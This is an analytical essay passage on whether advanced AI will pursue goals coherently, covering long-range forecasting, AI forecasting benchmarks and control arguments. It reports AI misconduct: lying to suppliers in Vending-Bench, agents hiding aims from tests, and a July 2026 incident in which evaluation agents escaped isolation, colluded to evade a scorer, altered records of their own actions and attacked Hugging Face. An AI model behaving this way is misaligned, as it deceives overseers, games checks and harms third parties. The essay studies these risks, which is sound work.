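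The same researcher's better point was that companies try to reduce their models' total error, with no particular pressure on how it divides between bias and variance. So even if models become much better at long tasks, we don't know whether their remaining failures will be consistent or scattered. An agent with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should fail consistently, since it would know the best way to reach that goal and have little reason to vary. Finding that capable models fail in scattered ways would therefore be some evidence against the view that they are agents of this kind. One reader who defended the paper on these grounds still called the evidence extremely weak.

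This evidence leaves out two important kinds of failure. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded the right things, and they expect bias to dominate when training rewards the wrong ones. The paper gives no reason to expect that conduct such as Claude Opus 4.6's lies to suppliers in Vending-Bench will become rarer. According to the critique, a system hiding its real aims would also behave well while it was being tested. One of the researchers replied that such deception would count as bias, since it consistently leads to an outcome nobody wanted. That is true by definition, but a test can record the bias only if the system acts on its real aims during the test.

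The researchers conceded part of the criticism. In their first reply, they said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* defines "an AI's incoherence", while the revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In the blog post by Hägele and colleagues, a heading that stated that scale does not imply "supercoherence" now refers only to the coherence of errors, and they added a passage explaining that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets.

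The link between length and error-incoherence has held up best under criticism, though its cause is unknown and the models tested are from 2025. The claim about size is now only that making a model larger does not reliably make its errors more consistent. This is still evidence against the view that coherence comes automatically with scale, but it does not support the stronger hypothesis that more intelligent systems are less coherent. The revised abstract keeps the forecast that advanced AI will tend to cause accidents and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That forecast has the weakest support because it extends results from exam questions and software tests to systems and situations unlike any the researchers studied.

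It also depends on whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with one another, and the researchers acknowledged in their first reply that they had not studied this. An agent might adopt a different unwanted goal each time it starts, then pursue only that goal for a month. Its failures would vary widely between runs, so its error-incoherence would be high, yet each run would show the persistent behaviour that the catastrophe argument describes. Such an agent may be unlikely, because if small accidents of context can change its goal at the start of a run, they can probably change it again during the run. Measuring consistency within a run would require long runs and a way to tell which goal each error served, and the experiments with keys and cheese show how hard it is to identify a goal from behaviour.

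## How much long-range planning pays in an unpredictable world

An agent that kept to one goal for years would gain little from its persistence if long plans worked no better than short ones. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that anyone who tries to steer a company or a state is roughly in this position. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but to gain a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy.

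### From chess to running a company

In the 1990s and 2000s, a human and a chess program working together could beat a program alone. Today's programs are so strong that the human would probably add nothing. The same may not happen to chief executives, because chess is unusually easy to plan in. Its rules never change, each position allows few legal moves, and a program in training can go back to an earlier position and try something else. A company can't rerun last year to see what would have happened at a lower price, and its results depend on many people who are hard to predict.

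Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if somebody can judge the finished work on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a game of chess. Maximising a country's GDP over a generation is long-term, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the country has carried it out. A reader objected that scientists also follow programmes for years before anyone knows whether they will work, while many chief executives care mostly about the next quarter. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who plans far ahead, but the distinction between short-term and long-term goals still holds.

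Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from humans only if systems with long-term goals were much more powerful than those without them in several key domains. Otherwise, humans could defend themselves with short-term AI systems. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can justify each proposal by its effect on a measure that people understand, such as market share. A superhuman chief executive might have a strategy with no short justification, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is an answer to every possible reply. The firm's board would have to trust it for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would.

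They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

This inference is weak because, as several readers pointed out, selecting for many qualities at once lowers the average of each. Suppose companies pick the most suitable person in every thousand, and test scores correlate with suitability at only 0.25. If both are normally distributed, the people picked will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, but only 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 in test scores. The Swedish data are therefore compatible with higher scores helping at every level. They also can't show how useful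 abilities far outside the human range would be.

### How far ahead a better forecaster can see

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that beyond some time horizon, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as quoting the historical average. Extra skill therefore helps only at intermediate horizons, where a question is neither trivial nor hopeless.

A simple model shows why better measurement has such limited value. If a small initial error e₀ doubles every day, then

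error after t days = e₀ × 2ᵗ

and a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable limit E, which takes

range = log₂(E / e₀) days.

If errors double every day, a forecast that starts with an error of 0.1 degrees reaches the limit of 6.4 degrees in six days. Measuring the starting temperature 1,000 times more precisely adds log₂ 1,000, or about ten, days. Another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more. The gain depends on the doubling time, so if errors doubled once a year, the first thousandfold improvement would add about ten years.

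Prediction is even more limited in some systems, such as turbulent air, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. If the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast range by one day, the second by half a day, the third by a quarter and so on, then no amount of precision will extend it by more than two days.

Knowledge of the present also becomes less useful over time when a quantity tends to return to its average. Suppose a shop has an unusually good month, and on average 80% of the excess carries over from each month to the next. After a year, only 0.8¹², or about 7%, of the excess is left. Knowing this month's sales exactly would reduce the error variance of a forecast for a year ahead by about 0.5%, so the forecast would be hardly better than the long-run average.

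One critic of the essay replied that this picture applies only to systems that stay within a fixed range and settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation. Wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time, and whether a growing quantity will be higher than it is today can be easier to predict for the distant future than for the near future. Suppose a quantity grows by 2% a year on average, with independent random shocks that have a standard deviation of 4% a year. The chance that it will be higher than today is 69% after one year. After 16 years, the expected growth is about 32% and the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks is only 4 × √16 = 16%, so the chance is about 98%.

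Barak answered that a simple baseline already captures such trends, and that what remains is mostly noise over long periods. This answer is good but incomplete. Anyone can extrapolate a predictable trend, so it gives a superhuman planner no advantage over a competent person. The planner benefits from its greater ability only where there are predictable patterns that simple rules miss.

The critic suggested that, because many processes run at once at different speeds, a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to the fast ones. A company that wants a factory in ten years needs to know whether the region will have enough electricity and engineers, but it doesn't have to forecast each day's deliveries. The supply of electricity and engineers depends on decisions that people are making now about power stations and schools.

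Averages are not always easier to forecast than single events, however. *Systematic assessment of the effects of space averaging and time averaging* (2022) examines the common belief that weather forecasters can predict a week's rainfall better than a day's. Whether they can depends on which days are averaged. Forecasts get worse as the averaging period extends from a fixed date further into the future, but improve as it extends from that date back towards the present, because it then includes nearer days.

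Social life contains both predictable and unpredictable processes. Prices on a busy exchange are hard to predict because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears. A close election or a song's success can depend on small accidents. But the number of 70-year-olds in a country ten years from now depends mainly on how many 60-year-olds it has today. Technical projects are often the most predictable because engineers design them that way. A bridge with a large safety margin will stand however traffic varies, and a space probe can follow a plan for years. An attempt to take control from humans would combine technical steps, such as building computing facilities, with much less predictable ones, such as dealing with governments that had noticed.

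*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how well social systems can be predicted, but says that nobody knows where it lies in the real world. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) gives reasons to think that human strategists fall short of it. They have limited attention and memory, and the same person often answers identical questions differently. Language models could reduce some of these problems, though they may reproduce distortions in their training text. If human strategists are far below the limit, a better planner could outperform them even in a chaotic world.

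Another reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none would. The logic is correct, but the AI would also have to recognise the strategy in advance, which unpredictability makes difficult.

### Whether short-range training keeps goals short

Barak and Edelman expect most powerful systems to come from training on short-term objectives. When a reward comes only after a long series of actions, each with some risk of a dead end, successes become exponentially rarer as the series lengthens, until there are too few to learn from. They also noted in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. That is no longer true, since developers now use it to train language models on programming tasks with many steps, where automatic tests supply the reward.

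They also argue that short-term training gives a system no reason to acquire long-term goals. An AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then get high scores on everything afterwards. But if training rewards each task separately, it never rewards that sacrifice. Similarly, GPT-3 could have made its own text very easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over. It didn't, because its training rewarded it for predicting the next word of human writing, and never for making later words predictable.

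The replies describe two ways in which long-term goals might appear anyway. In one, a business trains an AI to write code. Rewarding the AI for measured results, such as the next day's sales, might produce better code than having people judge the code itself. But the AI might then learn to tamper with the measurements. When the owners discover this a week later, they may judge results over a month instead, which rewards any tampering that stays hidden for a month. By repeating this correction, they could gradually train a long-range planner without intending to.

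Alternatively, a system could acquire some long-term goal by chance during training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to score well, because high scores keep training from changing that goal. Very many long-term goals, but few short-term ones, would lead to high scores this way. One response called this plausible but speculative, because it depends on which kinds of goals training tends to produce, and nobody can reliably determine that without studying closely comparable systems. The CoinRun agent shows that training can produce an unintended goal, but that agent had no long-term plan and hid nothing.

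Defenders with short-term tools may also get less help than the essay assumes. Barak pointed out that security experts already catalogue and score software vulnerabilities, so "find and fix the flaws" is a fairly clear task for an AI. The critic replied that even a mathematical proof of security covers only a model of the system, and an attacker might exploit a hardware fault that the model leaves out. Protection against biological attacks is even harder to specify. But humans would probably find it easier than an AI to win other people's trust, although an AI could hide behind a human representative.

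### AI forecasters against skilled people

Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on how much AI systems can foresee. The best-known benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions are generated from data series, such as interest rates, while others come from prediction markets and similar platforms and often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

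The human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. The newer systems have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected that the comparison measures improving machines against a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

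Market questions are further complicated because the humans and many of the AI systems saw a recent market price before answering. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entrants and found that 442 had done significantly worse than the price. None had done demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored about 70.9. A high score on these questions may therefore reflect the traders' judgement more than the forecaster's.

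The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions, without showing the bots the professionals' answers. Between 2024 and mid-2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 9 to 20 points per question. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from a draw, although the top four individual forecasters were all human. In another Metaculus contest in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

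These results cover short periods; the questions in the spring tournament all resolved within about five months. Two studies look at how performance within such periods changes with the time left before the outcome. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), AI agents answered 62–65% of questions correctly when they forecast early and 77–80% when they forecast one day before the outcome.

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the advantage over a baseline. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with market prices, which the models did not see, at five points in the life of 150 markets with a median length of 89 days. Claude Opus 4.5's squared error was about 17% smaller than the market's just after a market opened and 83% larger just before it closed. All ten models did better relative to the market at the start than at the end.

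The AI advantage may be larger early in a market partly because the price is a weaker baseline then. Few people have traded in a new market, so its price may leave out public information that a model can find by searching the web. By the end, the price reflects much more trading. The result therefore may not show that the AI advantage itself grows with distance, which would count against the essay. Lee and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for these comparisons, and a few months is much shorter than the timescale of the strategies that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

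There is almost no evidence on how accurate longer-range forecasts are. *ForecastBench* (2025) asks for some forecasts as far as ten years ahead, but the superforecasters' three-year forecasts from July 2024 can't be scored until mid-2027. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the questions resolved so far were mostly those with the shortest horizons. The general review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers it an open question whether good calibration on short-range, well-specified questions carries over to long-range, vague ones.

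Records of human forecasting don't fill this gap in the evidence. Open Philanthropy looked for evaluations of past long-range forecasts and found them too limited to teach much. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts equally accurate overall. This could mean that extra expertise adds little over about three years, or that the two groups had different strengths that balanced out.

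### Steering instead of predicting

A system could have a perfect record in these tournaments and still be a poor planner. Someone else has written the questions, and deciding what to ask is often the harder part of strategy. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems that wrote forecasting questions assumed data existed when it didn't and left it unclear what would count as a yes. A planner must also know what its own actions would cause. A forecaster who notices that firms with large advertising budgets tend to grow may predict their growth correctly without knowing whether a struggling firm would grow if it advertised more.

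In other respects planning is easier than forecasting, because a planner can act on what it sees, as a person does when balancing a broom on one hand. Suppose a machine's deviation from its proper setting doubles every day. If nobody intervenes, a deviation of 0.01 units grows to more than ten million units in 30 days. If an operator measures the deviation every morning to within 0.01 units and corrects for it, at most 0.01 remains, which grows to at most 0.02 by the next morning. Fresh disturbances would add a little each day, but the operator would correct for those too. The operator can therefore say roughly where the machine will be in a month without knowing which corrections it will need.

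Long-range goals can still be useful when the future is unpredictable, because an agent can keep a distant goal fixed and revise its route whenever something unexpected happens. But it has to observe the situation often and respond before errors grow too large to correct. Control is also harder when other people are working against the agent. For example, a company has less control over its market than over its own budget, because competitors react to any attempt to steer the market.

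Uncertainty can also make general-purpose resources more attractive. Suppose there are 20 equally likely futures. A plan made for one of them is worth 10 units if that future arrives and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 units on average. Savings worth 1 unit in every future are worth twice as much. An agent that cannot predict which future will arrive would therefore do better to save, and it may do better to acquire computing power or allies for the same reason. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about a similar preference for keeping options open.

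An agent could therefore gain power over a long period without the elaborate strategies that Barak and Edelman criticise. But any human organisation can also follow the simple rule "gather resources and respond to events". An AI that followed it would get ahead mainly by carrying out the short steps faster or better, and Barak and Edelman already expect AI to excel at such tasks. Their case then depends on humans having equally good short-term systems that do what their users want. One reader doubted that the humans in such a partnership would stay in charge for long. A chief executive who approves every proposal from an AI adviser, because the adviser is usually right, has already handed over most of the decisions.

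## Whether serious harm requires a coherent agent

If people hand more decisions to AI systems, the harm those systems could do depends partly on whether they pursue goals consistently. Critics of the catastrophe argument doubt that AI systems will be this consistent, and infer that their failures will be survivable. On the hot mess view of Sohl-Dickstein (2023), failures caused by inconsistency would look like industrial accidents and be obvious throughout development, whereas a perfectly coherent system with a bad goal could cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests.

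The inference leaves out how much coherence a given harm requires. A factory explosion requires none. A war requires a good deal, though the governments that fight wars are often divided and change their aims partway through. Permanently disempowering humanity, as in premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument, probably requires more than a war does, because people would resist.

### Useful systems with weak goals

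Grace gives the most careful support for the critics' inference. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function. No physical agent maximises exactly, so all of them, including people, are pseudo-agents, but they differ enormously in strength. A thermostat is a very weak one, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is slightly stronger. A very strong one might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

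A weak pseudo-agent can still be useful. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot might tidy a house reliably, but no part of it searches for ways to get a tidy house, so it would not discover a strange new way to do it, such as locking the family out. It would also have no tendency to become more coherent, unless some of its rules happened to make it modify itself.

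More capable systems might have the same limitation. Grace describes AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them to do that.

Customers may prefer less agentic systems. If strong maximisers do terrible damage when their goals are slightly wrong, they should also do minor damage in everyday use, and buyers will notice. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the most profitable level of agency to be well below the maximum, though probably higher than would be best for society, because some side effects harm people other than the buyer.

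This shows that useful systems needn't be dangerous maximisers, but not that companies will settle for the safe ones. The robot is safe because it can't search for new methods, which is a serious handicap in a firm, where no list of rules could cover every situation. Grace accepts that the outcome depends on how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are and how much goal-directedness disaster requires, but nobody has measured either.

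Grace's comparison with corporations helps separate serious harm from catastrophe. A company whose departments have conflicting goals can sell a dangerous product for decades, because each department only has to keep doing its usual job. Serious and lasting harm therefore doesn't require much coherence. No company has taken control of the world, but incoherence is only one possible reason. Another is that companies depend on employees who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. A company staffed mainly by AI systems might have fewer of these safeguards even if it were no more coherent.

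### Amodei's objection to the single narrow goal

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei objects to the claim that power-seeking makes disaster inevitable. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that the claim depends on assuming AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks Anthropic's research on how models represent themselves and adopt personas suggests that they are much more psychologically complex.

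Amodei rejects the assumption that a model would have one permanent goal, but he still thinks it could behave coherently for long enough to do terrible harm. A model might decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, come to believe that it is playing a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players, or develop a personality during training that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. Amodei says that these states are not exactly power-seeking, but that they could still lead to "coherent, destructive behavior".

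A reply called *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that proponents never hid the assumption of a single goal. They argued for it, and one argument is that an agent with several aims can end up acting almost as if it had only one. Suppose an agent divides its resources between two aims, giving x units to one and y to the other, and maximises

U = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − 1/(1 + y)).

Each part approaches 1 as its aim gets more resources, but the part that depends on x approaches it much faster. With 1,000 units to divide, the best split gives about 14 to the first aim and 986 to the second. With a million units, the first aim gets only about 28. An observer watching where the resources went would think the agent cared about one thing.

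However, the first aim has not lost much, because 14 units already bring it within about a millionth of its maximum. If that aim were human welfare, and 14 units were enough for everybody to live well, people would have little reason to object. The argument is alarming only if none of the agent's aims protects what people need. It also depends on the agent maximising a sum of this sort, and Amodei doubts that real models do.

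Another critic of the essay argued that a system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for what people want from AI, and that somebody could always build a stronger one that did seek power. A defender of Amodei replied that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chance of finishing some software, and still just write the code, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code gets written.

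The defender distinguished consequentialist reasoning, which looks for the action most likely to bring about an outcome, from "shaped cognition", which relies on habits that have worked before. People use both. Nobody could have landed on the Moon by habit, but experts in established fields often recognise the right move without working it out. In the defender's view, current language models seem to depend mainly on shaped cognition, so they may not seek power unless training makes them seek it. The argument is most convincing for ordinary tasks. It is less clear what a programming agent would do if its usual methods kept failing and it had plenty of time to look for others.

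### How a mess can be powerful

The most common reply to the critics is that humans are incoherent too. People forget their resolutions, want incompatible things and sabotage their own plans. Yet they have built roads and helicopters, and the fate of gorillas now depends on human decisions. One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's survey suggested asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Another argued that if the US Congress, which ranked among the least coherent organisations in the survey, had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted, it would surely still try to keep that power.

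Grace argues that humans dominate other species mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge and have institutions that help them work together, rather than because each human is clever. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann on the staff. One inconsistent AI that was slightly cleverer than a person would therefore not automatically gain humanity's advantages. A large group of AI systems might, and Grace guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating.

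Sohl-Dickstein has suggested a simple way to combine ability and coherence:

effective capability = total capability × share of it used coherently.

If a system has a capability of 100 and uses half of it coherently, its effective capability is 50. A later system with a capability of 400 that uses only a fifth of it coherently has an effective capability of 80, so it is less coherent but more powerful. Falling coherence would make AI less effective only if it fell faster than capability rose. Nobody has units for either quantity, so the formula can't predict whether this will happen, but it shows that a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence is not reassuring by itself. Developers and customers also select for something like effective capability, so a brilliant system that kept undoing its own work would struggle to compete with a less brilliant one that didn't.

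Sohl-Dickstein does not claim that messy systems are harmless, and has called losing control of a collection of them worryingly plausible.

A commentator on the hot mess research proposed a distinction between relative and absolute coherence that explains much of the disagreement. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much useful work the system can organise towards one task. Suppose nine of a new company's ten employees do work that helps its only product. Years later it has 100,000 employees and puts 20,000 of them on its largest project, where half the work is wasted. Its relative coherence has fallen, but its absolute coherence has risen, because its largest project now gets the useful work of 10,000 people instead of nine.

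Becoming more capable can produce the same pattern in one person. A baby can do few things, and does most of them to get fed and comfortable. An adult has far more abilities, and many of them have little to do with one another. Someone who has just learned an area of mathematics from a textbook can solve more problems, but may not see how the new theorems relate to the ones they already knew.

The critics' evidence is mostly about relative coherence, while the catastrophe argument depends on absolute coherence. The hot mess measurements fit neither definition well, since they compare a model's errors across separate attempts. But some kinds of relative incoherence can limit what a system achieves. Someone who takes up acrobatics without connecting it to the rest of their life wastes an opportunity but doesn't undo anything. Someone who repeatedly makes and abandons commitments may never finish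 anything that takes a year. Similarly, an AI with many unrelated projects could still complete one of them, but an AI that kept reversing its own decisions probably could not.

A system capable enough to limit the damage from its inconsistencies may do better to leave some of them unfixed and put the effort into its projects. This weakens the claim that very capable systems will become perfectly coherent, but not the claim that they could be dangerous.

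### What might make systems more coherent

Grace's 2021 argument about coherence relied on an agent that notices and repairs its own inconsistencies. Other pressures could come from the people who build and buy AI systems, and would apply even if no system ever examined its own preferences.

The simplest reason to expect goal-directed systems is demand. Shah, who rejected the attempt to derive goals from coherence theorems, thinks people will probably build such systems anyway, because what they want is easy to describe as a goal. Goal-directed systems can also find methods that nobody had thought of, as AlphaGo did with one move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that AI systems that act on their own will outcompete those that only give advice, partly because waiting for a human to approve each step is slow.

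Shah points out that the demand for pursuing long-term goals applies to the person and the AI together. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan for that day and no further. The pair would pursue a long-term goal even though the AI had none. Shah does not claim this would be safe, since a very powerful AI could do a lot of damage in a day. People would also be tempted to delegate more decisions to the AI as it became better at making them.

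Grace suggests this temptation would be weakest for large, slow tasks, where AI agents might do only slightly better than people with AI tools. At fast, frequent tasks, agents might do much better. Similarly, a person who is good at mental arithmetic can save money on groceries, because nobody gets out a calculator for every item. The advantage disappears for a large financial decision, since using a calculator takes very little time compared with the decision itself. Customers may also distrust an agent whose motives nobody can check. The argument from demand would look wrong if reliable long-range agents were on sale and companies that left strategy to people with good tools did just as well as companies that bought the agents.

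Training on long tasks also pushes systems towards coherence, because it rewards those that keep many different actions directed at the same result. One participant in an online debate described this coherence as a requirement of tasks, not of minds. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the model itself becomes coherent or only a single run of the model with its instructions and harness.

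The difference between a coherent run and a coherent model matters because a run ends. A sceptic in the same debate observed that models seem to want to carry out each instruction and then stop. If they had a general desire to complete tasks, the sceptic argued, they would ask for more work or manoeuvre to get it, and they don't. A researcher who had tested OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed, saying that instruction-following and confusion could not fully explain what the models did in those tests, and that they seemed to have preferences about what happened after the current episode. If models trained on tasks lasting months dropped a task as soon as they were told to, and carried no aims over to the next one, that would be good evidence that training on long tasks makes individual runs coherent without making the model coherent across runs.

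Another test would be to train a model to deny knowing some fact, then see how hard it is to extract that fact. A researcher who works on such experiments guessed that it would not be very hard, even with smarter models. If so, a model could be excellent at long tasks and still be bad at hiding an aim from a determined questioner. Most stories in which an AI hides its real goal for years require it to be good at both.

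Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that the ability to carry out long tasks goes with wanting things. A plan that lasts for months will run into surprises, and a system that succeeds anyway must keep finding new routes to the same result. Soares uses "wanting" to mean roughly this behaviour, without making any claim about feelings.

That definition alone nearly makes the claim true, so no experiment could count against it. The worrying further claim, that such a system would treat its makers' objections as one more surprise to work around, could be false. Human employees often accept such objections. A manager may go to great lengths to keep a project running during a strike at a supplier, then accept the board's decision to cancel it. If an AI got past every technical obstacle in a year-long project but reliably stopped when an authorised person told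 it to, even in situations unlike its training, then it could have long-range ability without the dangerous kind of wanting.

### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on these questions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

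The investigators studied less than a week of the incident in detail. The main message board opened on the evening of 8 July, and the attack grew rapidly on 11 July. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

No agent had to keep going for the whole period. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, new agents joined as others ran out of budget, finished their tasks or failed in some other way. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. A study of how long one agent can pursue a goal would not measure this. The effort could continue after losing a member because its records and division of labour were on the board.

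The agents' aim was only to pass the test. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the same joint report, says that an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the permitted way, though the benchmark's makers had not intended this. Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the right answers, but they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of their later work was aimed at evading the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

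In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that checked for this, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Because they were wrong about the scorer, they spent days on a problem that did not exist, and they never found out. A critic could fairly call this a huge failure of judgement, but it did not protect Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered because of that mistake.

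Impossible tasks and imperfect isolation made the attack possible, but it was not simply an accident, because the agents then did many things that served the same end. Redwood Research reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period joined in. Their instructions had told them to use only the specified weakness, and they worked very hard to get round that restriction. Soares's argument would lead us to expect this kind of behaviour, but the test had asked the agents to hack something.

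There is also little sign of a lasting goal beyond the test. Whenever investigators could tell why agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection. An agent that wanted access to computers for its own sake would have had a reason to stay.

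The best description is therefore that the agents pursued a task much too far, but this does not explain everything. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would not usually do that. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or already expected the scorer to reject them. A general inclination to help other agents also seems to have contributed. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have produced this inclination, but the investigators were not allowed to examine whether it did.

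The agents' motives also varied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an online discussion of the report, quotes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Another agent, which had done as much as any to make the attack possible, vetoed a plan to manipulate people. This fits Amodei's picture of models with several motives better than one of models with a single narrow goal. But in a group of several hundred, one refusal made no difference to the outcome. Inconsistency between copies of a model protects against harm only if enough copies refuse, or if one of them tells somebody what is happening.

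The group was not well organised either. Its members duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict with each other. The agents had only moderate relative coherence, but they still organised several hundred participants around one operation. This is strong evidence that a serious attack doesn't require a single agent with a consistent long-term goal. It is much weaker evidence that a permanent loss of human control doesn't require one, because people at Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out.

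The incident also bears on the idea that incoherent failures will be obvious, and therefore manageable. Earlier agents had already used the same software to leave messages for each other and had gained administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its tests, tried to fix the problem and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day new agents had found another way to communicate. They had no memory of the earlier message board. They did not need a persistent goal to repeat the behaviour, because similar models in a similar situation were likely to arrive at the same solution.

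There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this one incident. About 95% of the agents that took part were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, so ordinary models may be less inclined to behave this way. The investigators could not run that model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, so the full history may contain longer or more ambitious projects than the one the investigators described.

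*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Whether a similar failure could be much worse depends partly on the task. A hacking test ends when the agent gets its score, so the agents had little reason to keep whatever access they gained. An agent told to increase a company's revenue every year would have no such stopping point, and lasting control over money and computers would be useful for that task even if the agent had no goal of its own.
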